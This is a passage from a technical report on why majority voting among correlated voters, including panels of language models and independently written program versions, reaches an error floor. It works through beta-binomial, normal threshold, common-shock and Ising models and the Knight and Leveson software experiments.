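since N + 2 and N are interchangeable at this accuracy. The sign makes sense. Chance turns some items with θ just below 1/2 into failures and rescues some with θ just above it. When the density is falling at 1/2, there are more items to lose than to rescue.

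For Beta(1, 4), g′(1/2) = −3, so the probability of majority failure exceeds its limit of 1/16 by about 3/(8N). The approximation gives an excess of 0.00371 for 101 voters, where the exact value is 0.00366, and 0.034 for 11 voters, where the exact value is 0.030. For a general beta, g′(1/2) = 2(α − β)g(1/2), which is negative whenever μ is below 1/2.

Lopes derived the constant 1/8 while studying random forests, which classify by majority vote among many randomly grown decision trees. Earlier work had established the 1/N rate but not the constant. Lopes's result requires a density that is differentiable at 1/2 and has no abrupt jumps nearby.

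Majority failure falls much faster when voters err independently. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) cite Hoeffding's inequality in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, which bounds the failure probability for independent voters by exp(−2N(1/2 − μ)²). At μ = 0.2, each additional pair of independent voters eventually multiplies this probability by about 0.64. Under Beta(1, 4), doubling a large panel only halves the gap between the failure probability and its plateau, and that gap is already small compared with the plateau.

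The two cases differ in how many items lie near θ = 1/2. The majority's answer on an item is nearly certain once 1/√N is small compared with the distance between θ and 1/2. Liu shows that if no item lies within δ of 1/2, majority failure is within exp(−2Nδ²) of its limit, so it converges exponentially even when errors are correlated. The two coins have δ = 0.1, so this bound is still 0.13 at 101 voters. If θ has a bounded density with no smoothness at 1/2, Liu guarantees only a rate of 1/√N.

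These figures are averages over panels drawn from the pool. A particular panel's failure rate varies around the average, and Lopes shows that, for large N, the standard deviation is at most g(1/2)/(2√N). With 101 voters and Beta(1, 4), this bound is 2.5 percentage points, much larger than the 0.37-point gap between the average panel and the plateau. The standard deviation reaches the bound if each voter has its own threshold and errs on every item whose θ exceeds it. Real ensembles can vary much less. In forests of 500 trees on six datasets, Lopes found standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.48 points.

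### Redundant software

Engineers encountered this plateau long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program independently and a voter passes on the majority output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analysed this method for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, with applications such as flight control in mind. They define θ(x), the intensity of coincident errors, as the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs fail on input x. Inputs arrive at random according to how the software is used, which gives θ a distribution, and the N versions are a random sample from the population. The probability that an average N-version system fails is then the binomial probability that a majority of versions fail, averaged over the distribution of θ.

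Eckhardt and Lee use the model of the preceding sections without the beta assumption. Like this report, they count a system as failed if most of its versions fail, even if the wrong outputs differ. They prove that versions fail independently only if θ is the same on practically every input.

No measurements of θ, the probability that a program fails on a given input, were available, so the example distributions were chosen because they seemed plausible. In one, θ is zero on 98.98% of inputs and ranges from 0.01 to 0.10 on the rest, with higher values rarer. A single version fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴. Bringing the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ would take 5 versions if failures were independent, but takes 17 under this model. Using 5 versions instead of one lowers the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, whereas independence predicts more than five. Because θ never exceeds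 0.10, the plateau in this example is zero, so coincident errors increase the number of versions needed without limiting how far the failure probability can fall.

A small change in the share of programs that fail on the hardest inputs can greatly change how many versions a majority vote needs. Eckhardt and Lee compare two populations of programs. In the first, a version fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, and 5% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. In the second, those figures are 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 15%. Reducing the probability of majority failure below 10⁻⁹ takes 9 versions from the first population and 21 from the second. If versions failed independently, three from either population would be enough.

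Other examples include some inputs with θ at or above 1/2. In one, the failure probability never falls below 5 × 10⁻⁶, however many versions are added. In another, the system is most reliable with 7 versions. Adding more makes it less reliable, though still more reliable than a single version. If θ is 0.6 on some inputs and 0 on all others, every added pair of versions makes the system less reliable, even though a typical version rarely fails. An average failure probability below one half therefore does not ensure that redundancy helps.

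Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which voting cannot raise the average failure probability. If θ is the probability that a single system fails on an input, then for any distances a < b, inputs with θ between 1/2 − b and 1/2 − a must be at least as common as inputs with θ between 1/2 + a and 1/2 + b. Voting changes the failure probability on an input from θ to h(θ), the binomial probability of a wrong majority. This is a decrease when θ is below 1/2 and an increase when θ is above 1/2, and the change is the same size at θ and 1 − θ. Under the condition, the inputs where voting helps are at least as common as the matching inputs where it hurts, so the decreases at least offset the increases.

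The same pairing works for each step from N to N + 2, because Liu's expression for the change also switches sign when θ becomes 1 − θ. So majority failure never rises as the panel grows.

For a beta distribution the check takes one line. The ratio of the densities at 1/2 − t and 1/2 + t is

g(1/2 − t)/g(1/2 + t) = ((1/2 + t)/(1/2 − t))^(β − α),

which exceeds 1 for every t between 0 and 1/2 if α < β. That is the same as μ < 1/2. In a beta-binomial model with a mean error below one half, each added pair of voters therefore helps, and the plateau is a floor. This also means that the model cannot reproduce the case where 7 versions are best, or the two coins, where five voters are. An analyst who fits a beta to such a panel will predict improvements from extra voters that actually make it worse.

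The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions written by deliberately different methods. The section on independently written programs covers this extension.

### The effective number of votes

A common summary of correlated voting replaces N voters by a smaller number of independent ones. The variance of the number of wrong votes has N terms of size μ(1 − μ), one per voter, and N(N − 1) covariances of size ρμ(1 − μ). Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the share of wrong votes:

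Var(share) = μ(1 − μ)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

For independent votes this would be μ(1 − μ) divided by their number. The effective number of votes is therefore

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Fortuna and Bertalanič trace it to the design effect in Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. With ρ = 1/6, five voters are worth 3 votes, eleven are worth 4.1 and 101 are worth 5.7. The limit is 6. A later section reports measured values for panels of language models.

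Putting 1/ρ votes into the binomial formula, as this limit suggests, can give the wrong plateau. The table shows the results of this calculation for several distributions with μ = 0.2. A fair coin breaks ties, so an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it.

| Distribution of θ | ρ | 1/ρ | Failure of 1/ρ independent votes | Actual plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
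| Beta(4, 16) | 0.05 | 21 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.17 | 6 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| Beta(0.6, 2.4) | 0.25 | 4 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| 0 or 0.4, equally often | 0.25 | 4 | 0.104 | 0 |
| 0.1 on 80%, 0.6 on 20% | 0.25 | 4 | 0.104 | 0.200 |
| Beta(0.2, 0.8) | 0.50 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.169 |

Treating the panel as a smaller, effective number of independent votes gives nearly the right plateau for two of the beta distributions, but three distributions with exactly four effective votes have plateaus of 0, 0.10 and 0.20. They differ because the effective number preserves the variance of the vote share, while the plateau depends on how much of the distribution of θ lies above 1/2. With many independent votes, the share would be roughly normal around μ, but in a large correlated panel it follows the distribution of θ, whatever its shape.

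Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, note that the variance levels off at ρμ(1 − μ) and correctly conclude that adding agents does not guarantee increasingly reliable majorities. But majority failure can still fall to zero while the variance stays positive, as happens when θ is 0 or 0.4.

Correlation limits how much voting can achieve. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that the plateau differs from the single-voter error rate by at most 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ). On an item with error rate θ, adding voters without limit changes the failure probability by at most the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, which is never more than 2θ(1 − θ). The average of θ(1 − θ) across items is μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), which gives the bound. At μ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, even infinitely many voters cannot change the error rate by more than 3.2 percentage points.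 At ρ = 1/6 the bound is 27 points, which is more than the entire 20% error rate, so it does not limit the possible improvement.

### When every voter is wrong

The all-wrong rate behaves quite differently. Written with gamma functions, the previous section's formula for it under a beta distribution is

Γ(α + β)Γ(α + N)/(Γ(α)Γ(α + β + N)).

For large N, the ratio Γ(N + α)/Γ(N + α + β) is close to N^(−β), so the all-wrong rate falls to zero in proportion to N^(−β). For Beta(1, 4) the exact value is

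24/((N + 1)(N + 2)(N + 3)(N + 4)),

or about 24/N⁴. A panel of 101 voters is all wrong on about one item in 4.8 million. The majority of those 101 still fails on one item in 15.

All N voters can plausibly be wrong together only on items where 1 − θ is about 1/N or less. The beta density near θ = 1 is proportional to (1 − θ)^(β − 1), so the share of such items shrinks like N^(−β). The all-wrong rate therefore depends on the tail near θ = 1, and it falls slowly when β is small. Under Beta(0.2, 0.8), 101 voters are all wrong on about 0.5% of items.

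If a benchmark contains items that the whole pool always gets wrong, for example because the answer key is faulty, the all-wrong rate levels off at the share of those items as voters are added. A beta distribution cannot model this plateau because it assigns zero probability to θ = 1.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models, asking up to 30 copies of each to answer before explaining. On a hard subset of the knowledge test MMLU, the average share of items that every copy got wrong fell from 47.6% with one copy to 32.3% with 30. Across their benchmarks with definite answers, this share fell by 5 to 20 points, while a plurality vote gained almost nothing. To benefit from the extra copies, a system would have needed a reliable way to recognise a correct answer rather than just counting votes.

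### Jury theorems for correlated votes

Political theorists have proved versions of Condorcet's theorem in which a majority of correlated voters still becomes certain to be right as voters are added. These results seem to conflict with a plateau, but they limit the average covariance between voters. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews them. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority converges to the right answer if the average covariance is small enough. Pivato's generalisation requires the average covariance to become small as the population grows.

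Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a variable strays far from its mean, shows why such a condition works. With a mean error μ below 1/2,

P(majority failure) ≤ Var(share)/(1/2 − μ)².

The variance of the share of wrong votes is at most 1/(4N) plus the average covariance. If the average covariance goes to zero as voters are added, the probability of majority failure must too. In the exchangeable model, the covariance between any two voters is Var(θ), regardless of the number of voters. The theorem's condition therefore fails, so the plateau does not contradict the theorem. For Beta(1, 4), the bound levels off at 0.30, well above the true plateau of 1/16.

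Philip Boland's theorems of 1989 concern an opinion leader. A simple model of this kind shows how weak the leader's influence has to be. Let the leader be wrong with probability μ, and let every other voter copy the leader with probability r and otherwise err independently with probability μ. When the leader is wrong, each follower errs with probability r + (1 − r)μ. Majority failure goes to zero only if this is below 1/2, which means

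r < (1/2 − μ)/(1 − μ).

At μ = 0.2, the threshold for the copying probability r is 0.375. Followers who copy half of the time err with probability 0.6 when the leader is wrong and 0.1 when the leader is right, the same values as the two coins. The majority of a very large group of these followers is therefore wrong whenever the leader is. The errors of two followers have correlation ρ = r², so in this model the plateau jumps from 0 to 0.2 as ρ passes 0.14.

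Ladha proved a version of Condorcet's jury theorem for exchangeable voters in 1993, and both he and Sven Berg studied votes generated by a Pólya urn. Pivato reports their finding that a group voting this way is more reliable than an individual, but its reliability does not approach certainty as voters are added. The urn produces the beta-binomial distribution, so this is the same plateau in majority failure. The asymmetry condition explains why the group is still more reliable than an individual when α < β.

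A larger panel's failure rate depends on whether the new voters bring new sources of error. Suppose models come in families of five, with identical errors inside a family and independent errors between families. Then 505 models from 101 families do as well as 101 independent voters, because the average covariance shrinks as families join. Hard items, by contrast, raise the error rate of every voter, including any added later. Pivato cites a 2004 result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List for the extreme case where all voters rely on the same small set of unreliable sources. Even a very large population then cannot be more reliable than those sources.

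## Other latent-variable models and how far their answers differ

The beta distribution is a convenient model of how the latent error rate θ varies from item to item, but nothing about AI systems requires it. Other models use a different mixing distribution G. A fair comparison keeps the mean error at μ = 0.2 and the error correlation at ρ = 1/6, the values for Beta(1, 4), and changes only the shape of G.

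### The normal threshold model

In the normal threshold model, each voter has a hidden score on each item and errs if the score falls below a threshold. The score of voter i is

Zᵢ = √r W + √(1 − r) εᵢ.

All voters share W, which has a standard normal distribution across items and is low on hard ones. Each voter also has its own εᵢ, an independent standard normal variable. The *latent correlation* r is the correlation between two voters' scores. Each score is standard normal, so a threshold of Φ⁻¹(μ) gives every voter an error rate of μ, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

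Statisticians call this a one-factor Gaussian copula, where a copula is a rule for joining separate probabilities into a joint distribution. Credit analysts call it the Vasicek model and use it to model loans that default together.

Once W = w is known, the scores are independent, and each voter errs with probability

θ(w) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(μ) − √r w)/√(1 − r)).

The model is therefore another version of the hidden coin. For N voters, the probability of majority failure is the binomial probability of a wrong majority at θ(w), averaged over w. This average has no simple closed form, but a sum over w from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.5 approximates it accurately enough for a small panel.

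The plateau does have a closed form. By the limit theorem of the previous section, it is the probability that θ exceeds 1/2. This happens when √r W is below Φ⁻¹(μ), so the plateau is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ)/√r).

### Latent correlation and error correlation

The latent correlation r is a different number from ρ, the correlation between two voters' 0/1 error indicators. Writing c = Φ⁻¹(μ),

ρ = (Φ₂(c, c; r) − μ²)/(μ(1 − μ)),

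where Φ₂(c, c; r) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation r both fall below c. Solving this equation for r, given the observed share of items on which both voters fail, yields the *tetrachoric correlation*.

When r is between 0 and 1, ρ is always smaller than r, because an error indicator records only which side of the threshold a score fell on. The gap widens as errors become rarer. For a latent correlation of r = 0.5, ρ is 0.33 at a mean error of 0.5, 0.29 at 0.2, and 0.12 at 0.01.

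At μ = 0.2, an error correlation of 1/6 requires r ≈ 0.305. The plateau is then Φ(−0.842/0.553) = Φ(−1.523) ≈ 0.064, very close to the 0.0625 for Beta(1, 4). Using 1/6 in place of r would give 0.020, less than a third of the correct value.

The two models also agree closely for small panels. With three voters, the probability of majority failure is 0.142 under the normal model and 0.143 under the beta model, and with eleven it is 0.092 under both. The models differ more at extreme values of θ. The beta density is highest at θ = 0, while the normal model's density peaks at about 0.036 and falls to zero at both ends. Items that more than 90% of the pool gets wrong make up 1 in 10,000 under the beta model and 2.7 in 10,000 under the normal model. The choice of model matters more for the probability that every member of a large panel is wrong than for the probability of majority failure.

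### Error floors and measured latent correlations

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that under certain conditions no rule for combining the models' answers can avoid a positive plateau in the normal threshold model. Their theorem assumes that statements are equally likely to be true or false, and that the models are all equally accurate, better than chance, and as likely to err on true statements as on false ones. Majority vote is then the best rule, and its error probability converges to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ)/√r), which is positive for every r above 0.

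To check the statistical model, Turkmen and colleagues turned 4,183 medical exam questions from the benchmark MedMCQA into 8,366 true-or-false statements and put them to 12 language models. They gave each language model its own threshold and each pair its own latent correlation, which averaged 0.55. Although they fitted the statistical model only to pairs, errors simulated from it closely matched how often each number of language models failed together. On movie reviews, where each language model classified 91% to 96% correctly, the average latent correlation was 0.90. With a latent correlation of 0.90 and a 6% error rate, the majority of an infinitely large panel would be wrong on 5.1% of items.

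The same experiments are weaker evidence for the floor itself. Error stopped falling as Turkmen and colleagues added models, but they acknowledge that sparse data alone makes large ensembles worse under their rule. The rule assigns the most likely answer to each pattern of votes, and 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns, many of them rare or absent in the data used to fit it.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, by Haifeng Li and Mo Hai, lets the latent correlation depend on the right answer. When a committee approves or rejects items, its members' errors may be more correlated on good items than on bad ones, or the reverse. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code, and separating true answers from popular misconceptions.

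Between open-weight models from different families, the latent correlation averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the plateau formula implies that over this range the majority of even a very large committee is wrong 21% to 90% as often as a single voter. At a latent correlation of 0.59, the figure is 68%, which puts the plateau at 0.137. The matching error correlation is ρ ≈ 0.36, and a beta distribution with that correlation has a plateau of 0.140, so the two models still give nearly the same result.

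Repeated one-word verdicts from the same model shared errors even more. Their median latent correlation was 1.00, the highest value the estimator allows, and taking the majority of three reduced the loss by only 0.001. When five of the models could reason step by step about claims and evidence, the correlation between repeated verdicts from the same model on bad items fell to about 0.80.

The two studies disagree about whether models from the same family are more correlated than models from different families. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. Li and Hai found no clear difference after adjusting for the models' capability. Models from one developer can be similar in capability as well as in training, and a comparison that doesn't adjust for capability does not separate the effects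 of the two.

Li and Hai also tested these models on new items. They fitted parameters on half the items and predicted the loss of small committees on the other half, for every approval threshold and five ratios of the penalty for a false approval to the penalty for a false rejection. Predictions that assumed independence explained 84.0% of the variation in the losses. Using a single latent correlation for each kind of item raised this to 90.6%, and using a separate one for each pair raised it to 96.7%.

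Knowing the correlations helped less with choosing the threshold. Choosing it according to the costs, but assuming independence, reduced the average loss (multiplied by 100) from 60.25 under simple majority to 52.50. Including the correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. The individual estimates are rough, and 77% of the committees' estimated correlation matrices had to be adjusted to make them mathematically possible.

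### Common shocks

The simplest way to model shared failure is a *common shock*, a hidden state in which all voters fail together. Suppose this happens on a share s of items, and that voters err independently with probability p on the rest. Then

μ = s + (1 − s)p and ρ = s(1 − μ)/((1 − s)μ).

The values s = 0.04 and p = 1/6 again give μ = 0.2 and ρ = 1/6. The probability of majority failure is s plus (1 − s) times the binomial probability at p. It is 0.111 with three voters and 0.044 with eleven, and levels off at 0.04 as voters are added. The beta model's plateau is about 1.5 times as high. The common-shock plateau is lower because the model concentrates shared failure on a few items where every voter is wrong, so it reaches the same correlation with fewer failed majorities.

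*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) uses a milder shock. Nine voters each err 20% of the time under ordinary conditions, but in 10% of cases they rely on the same flawed evidence and err 80% of the time. The majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases, compared with 1.96% if the evidence is never flawed. Adding voters would help little, because the majority's error rate levels off at 10%.

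In that example a unanimous verdict is wrong 10% of the time, so unanimity offers little reassurance. If voters err 90% of the time when the evidence is flawed, the majority is wrong in 11.75% of all cases but in 24.28% of the unanimous ones. Krishnamaneni and Kurni use this pattern to decide which verdicts a more reliable checker should review. If the checker can review about a quarter of cases, reviewing the closest votes leaves an error rate of 9.98%, slightly worse than the 9.41% from choosing cases at random. Ranking cases by how much a check would reduce the expected error, which puts unanimous cases first, leaves 6.73%. These figures are exact calculations from assumed error rates, not measurements of real systems.

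Li and Hai show that the normal model can behave similarly. If errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval with one dissent. The common-shock model illustrates why. Suppose nine voters independently approve each good item with probability 0.8, while bad items follow the shock model with s = 0.04 and p = 1/6. All nine approve 13.4% of good items and 4.0% of bad ones, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Exactly eight approve 30.2% of good items but only 4 in a million bad ones, a ratio of about 70,000 to 1, because a dissenting vote rules out the shock.

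Real shocks are unlikely to be so absolute. If a few voters escaped each one, a single dissent would prove much less.

### Voters with unequal error rates

Hidden-variable models extend easily to voters with different accuracies. In the normal model, voter i gets its own mean error μᵢ, and so its own θᵢ(w). Given w, the errors are still independent, but the number of errors follows a *Poisson-binomial distribution*, the distribution of a sum of independent 0/1 variables with unequal probabilities. A program can build it up one voter at a time. If Pⱼ(k) is the probability of k errors among the first j voters, then

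Pⱼ(k) = (1 − θⱼ)Pⱼ₋₁(k) + θⱼPⱼ₋₁(k − 1).

Starting from P₀(0) = 1, the recursion gives the exact distribution for one value of w. Averaging over w gives the panel's majority failure.

The example in the section on fitting has five voters, four with an error rate of 0.1 and one with 0.6. Among the first four, the probabilities of 0 to 4 errors are 0.6561, 0.2916, 0.0486, 0.0036 and 0.0001. With the fifth included, the probabilities of three, four and five errors are 0.0306, 0.0022 and 0.0001, so the probability that a majority is wrong is 0.033.

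The same voters share some errors if certain items are harder for all of them. Suppose the four good voters err with probability 0.05 and the weak one with probability 0.56 on 90% of items, and these probabilities rise to 0.55 and 0.96 on the other 10%. Each voter's overall error rate is unchanged, but the recursion gives a majority-failure probability of 0.008 on ordinary items and 0.744 on hard ones, for a weighted average of 0.082.

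A beta-binomial model fitted to this panel by the method of moments has ρ̂ = 0.067 and predicts that a majority of five voters will be wrong with probability 0.086, which is nearly right. But if a developer enlarges the panel and keeps four good voters for each weak one, the average error rate on hard items is 0.632, so the majority eventually fails on all the hard items, which are 10% of the total. The fitted model predicts that the majority's error rate will level off at 0.8%.

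This large error occurs partly because the voters' unequal accuracies reduce the estimated correlation to about half its correct value, which is 0.13 in a large panel of this kind. With the correct value, the beta model would predict 0.042. The rest of the error arises because the model's smooth distribution does not fit two distinct kinds of item. A model can therefore predict well for the panel in hand and still extrapolate poorly.

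When each pair of voters has its own latent correlation, the votes are no longer independent given a single hidden variable, so the recursion does not apply. Li and Hai instead draw random correlated normal scores 200,000 times per committee and count the votes.

### Ising models

Ising models, which physicists developed for magnets, describe dependence between votes directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply them to language models that judge other models' output. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a set of votes, given the right answer, is proportional to

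exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where the second sum runs over pairs. The number hⱼ is judge j's own tendency to vote yes. The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together, and negative if they tend not to.

If the couplings are the same whichever answer is right, the pair terms cancel when the two answers are compared, and the best rule for combining the votes is a weighted vote. Otherwise, the rule must also account for which judges agree with each other.

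The second case can produce a plateau that a better rule avoids. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a version in which all judges are alike. Recording votes as xⱼ = +1 for yes and −1 for no, the probability of the N votes is proportional to

exp((b/2N)(Σxⱼ)² + hΣxⱼ).

Here b is the strength of the pull towards agreement, and h is a push towards yes. When b is below 1, the share of yes votes in a large panel settles near one value. When b is above 1 and h is very small, the share settles near one of two values, which are about equally far above and below one half.

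Suppose half of all statements are true. Let b = 0.5 and h = −0.3 for false statements, and b = 1.5 and h = 1/N for true ones. In a large panel of N judges, each judge is right on about 75% of false statements and 80% of true ones. False statements get about 25% yes votes. About 85% of true statements get about 93% yes votes, and the rest get only about 7%. The majority is wrong on the rest, which make up 7.6% of all statements, and adding more judges doesn't reduce that share. A rule that answers "true" when more than 85% of the votes agree, whether on yes or on no, and "false" otherwise is almost always right once the panel is large enough.

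Turkmen and colleagues prove that no rule can beat the majority's plateau, but in the Ising example one rule does. The results differ because the share of yes votes reveals more in the Ising example. In the normal threshold model, true and false statements can both produce any share of yes votes, so every rule makes some mistakes. Li and Hai prove this for all rules that use only the votes, even when the latent correlation depends on the right answer. In the Ising example, true and false statements produce different shares, so a user who knows those shares can tell the statements apart. Without labelled examples or a trustworthy model, the user has no obvious way to learn that a 93% majority against a statement means it is true.

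An Ising panel with equal, positive couplings can also be written as a hidden-variable model, because exp(bS²/2N) is the average of exp(√(b/N)Sz) over a standard normal z, where S = Σxⱼ. Given z, the votes are independent. But the distribution of their error rate changes with N, so a panel of 11 does not behave like 11 judges drawn from a panel of 101. Predicting a larger panel's performance therefore requires assuming how the couplings change as judges join.

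Modelling the dependence made a substantial difference on real data. Balasubramanian and colleagues used ten judges to decide whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate. The table gives the share of correct verdicts. Every method except the simple majority learned its parameters from the votes, without an answer key.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
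|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.804 | 0.695 | 0.561 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 0.820 | 0.694 | 0.737 |
| Ising, same couplings for both answers | 0.899 | 0.780 | 0.806 |
| Ising, separate couplings | 0.912 | 0.792 | 0.801 |

On summaries, most of the gain over the simple majority came from weighting the judges unequally, while on the other two tasks nearly all of it came from the couplings. Part of the majority's error in these experiments therefore came from the voting rule, and a better rule could have avoided it using the same votes.

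On the conference poster for the same work, Balasubramanian and colleagues report that couplings within a developer's family of models are consistently higher than those between families. On toxicity, the averages were 0.44 to 0.57 within families and 0.30 across them. The poster's figures show one exception, on summaries, where the two DeepSeek models had a coupling of 0.098, below the cross-family average of 0.111. Couplings across families were positive on all three tasks, so mixing developers reduces dependence but doesn't remove it. Couplings are on a different scale from r and ρ, so these numbers can't be compared with the latent correlations above.

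### What the mean and the correlation leave open

Every distribution in the next table has μ = 0.2 and ρ = 1/6. The last column is the limit as voters are added.

| Distribution of θ | 3 voters | 11 voters | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.143 | 0.092 | 0.0625 |
| Normal threshold, r = 0.305 | 0.142 | 0.092 | 0.064 |
| 1 on 4% of items, 1/6 on the rest | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| 1/3 on 60% of items, 0 on the rest | 0.156 | 0.073 | 0 |
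| 0.51 on 21.7% of items, 0.114 on the rest | 0.140 | 0.115 | 0.217 |

In the fourth row, the mean is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and two voters are both wrong with probability 0.6 × 1/9 = 1/15, so ρ = (1/15 − 0.04)/0.16 = 1/6. Since θ never reaches 1/2, a large enough panel is almost always right, but with three voters this row has the highest failure rate in the table.

For three voters, the shape of G has only a limited effect. The probability of majority failure is the average of 3θ² − 2θ³, and μ and ρ already determine the average of θ². Only the average of θ³ can vary, and the third and fourth rows show its two extremes, so any hidden-coin model with this mean and correlation gives a three-voter failure rate between 0.111 and 0.156. As the panel grows, the failure rate depends on more features of G's shape, and the range widens.

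Cantelli's inequality limits how high the plateau can be. For a variable with mean μ and variance σ², the probability of being at least t above the mean is at most σ²/(σ² + t²). Here σ² = ρμ(1 − μ) = 0.0267, and θ must be at least t = 0.3 above its mean to reach 1/2, so

plateau ≤ 0.0267/(0.0267 + 0.09) = 8/35 ≈ 0.229.

The Chebyshev bound from the previous section was higher, at 0.30, because Chebyshev's inequality also allows for values far below the mean. No bound smaller than 8/35 is possible, because moving the higher error rate in the last row from 0.51 towards 1/2, while adjusting the other numbers to keep μ and ρ fixed, brings the plateau as close to 8/35 as desired. But at exactly 1/2, the votes on the hard items are fair coin tosses, so the plateau drops to 4/35.

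*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) applies Cantelli's inequality to a finite panel of exchangeable voters. The resulting bound on majority failure falls as the correlation falls, and the paper infers that reducing correlation makes the majority more accurate. This inference does not hold in general, because the bound only limits the worst case. For example, the previous section's distribution with θ equal to 0 or 0.4 has the same mean as Beta(1, 4) and a higher correlation, but no plateau. The inference does hold for the plateau of the normal threshold model, which rises with r whenever μ is below 1/2.

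As the previous section showed, positive correlation alone does not imply a plateau. A strong enough correlation does, because it guarantees that voters err at least half the time on some share of the items. If θ is always below 1/2, then θ² is at most θ/2, so its average is at most μ/2, and the correlation must be below

(1/2 − μ)/(1 − μ).

At μ = 0.2 this limit is 0.375, which matches the figure from Fortuna and Bertalanič's bound in the previous section. Li and Hai's average latent correlation of 0.59 corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.36 at this mean error, just under the limit. Even with that much shared error, the mean and the correlation alone would not prove that a plateau exists.

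## Experiments with independently written programs

Software offers an unusually direct way to count shared errors. In N-version programming, a computer can run all the versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Each version is a voter and each input is an item. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that probability applies because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive, even though a program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time.

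### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the classic experiment with independently written programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, which examines radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 true-or-false outputs, and a program failed on an input if any output differed from that of a reference program.

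The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, and the average was 702. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. If each version had failed independently at its own rate, about 127 inputs would have defeated two or more. Knight and Leveson tested the difference with

z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P)),

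where K is the number of inputs on which two or more versions failed, n is the number of inputs, and P is the probability of such a coincidence under independence. Chance alone pushes z above 2.33 only 1% of the time. The observed value was 100.51.

Versions that contain the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but it made more than one version fail on only eight inputs. Knight and Leveson later found that apparently unrelated mistakes, sometimes in different parts of the programs, could also make versions fail on the same input. How often versions fail together is therefore better measured by running them than by counting the mistakes they share.

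### Objections to the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the student programmers' methods were too casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow diverse designs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that, where failure rates were available for comparison, their versions failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments. They found no evidence that any of the critics' experiments had tested for independence. They also kept their specification short on purpose, leaving out algorithms so that programmers could choose their own.

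Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to the definition of majority failure. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors, so a majority that fails in different ways should not count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable output has failed too. The dispute made no difference to their data, because a separate vote on each of the 241 outputs gave identical results.

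A later NASA-led experiment, in which John Kelly, one of the critics, took part, also rejected independence. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, it ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. The average failure rate was 0.6% for single versions and 0.02% for three-version systems, so redundancy greatly reduced failures even though they were correlated.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations assuming independence could greatly overstate the benefits of redundancy, not that redundancy was useless. They also warned that their result might not extend to other applications. The programs in their experiment had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

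Tests on a million inputs reveal little about very rare failures. Even if a system passes all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 per million. Regulators interpret the American requirement for critical aircraft systems as at most one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when failures must be this rare.

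### The beta-binomial model of program failures

Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the beta-binomial distribution for correlated failures like these. They used it in a model that predicts the reliability of a multiversion system from either measured failure counts or a chosen distribution.

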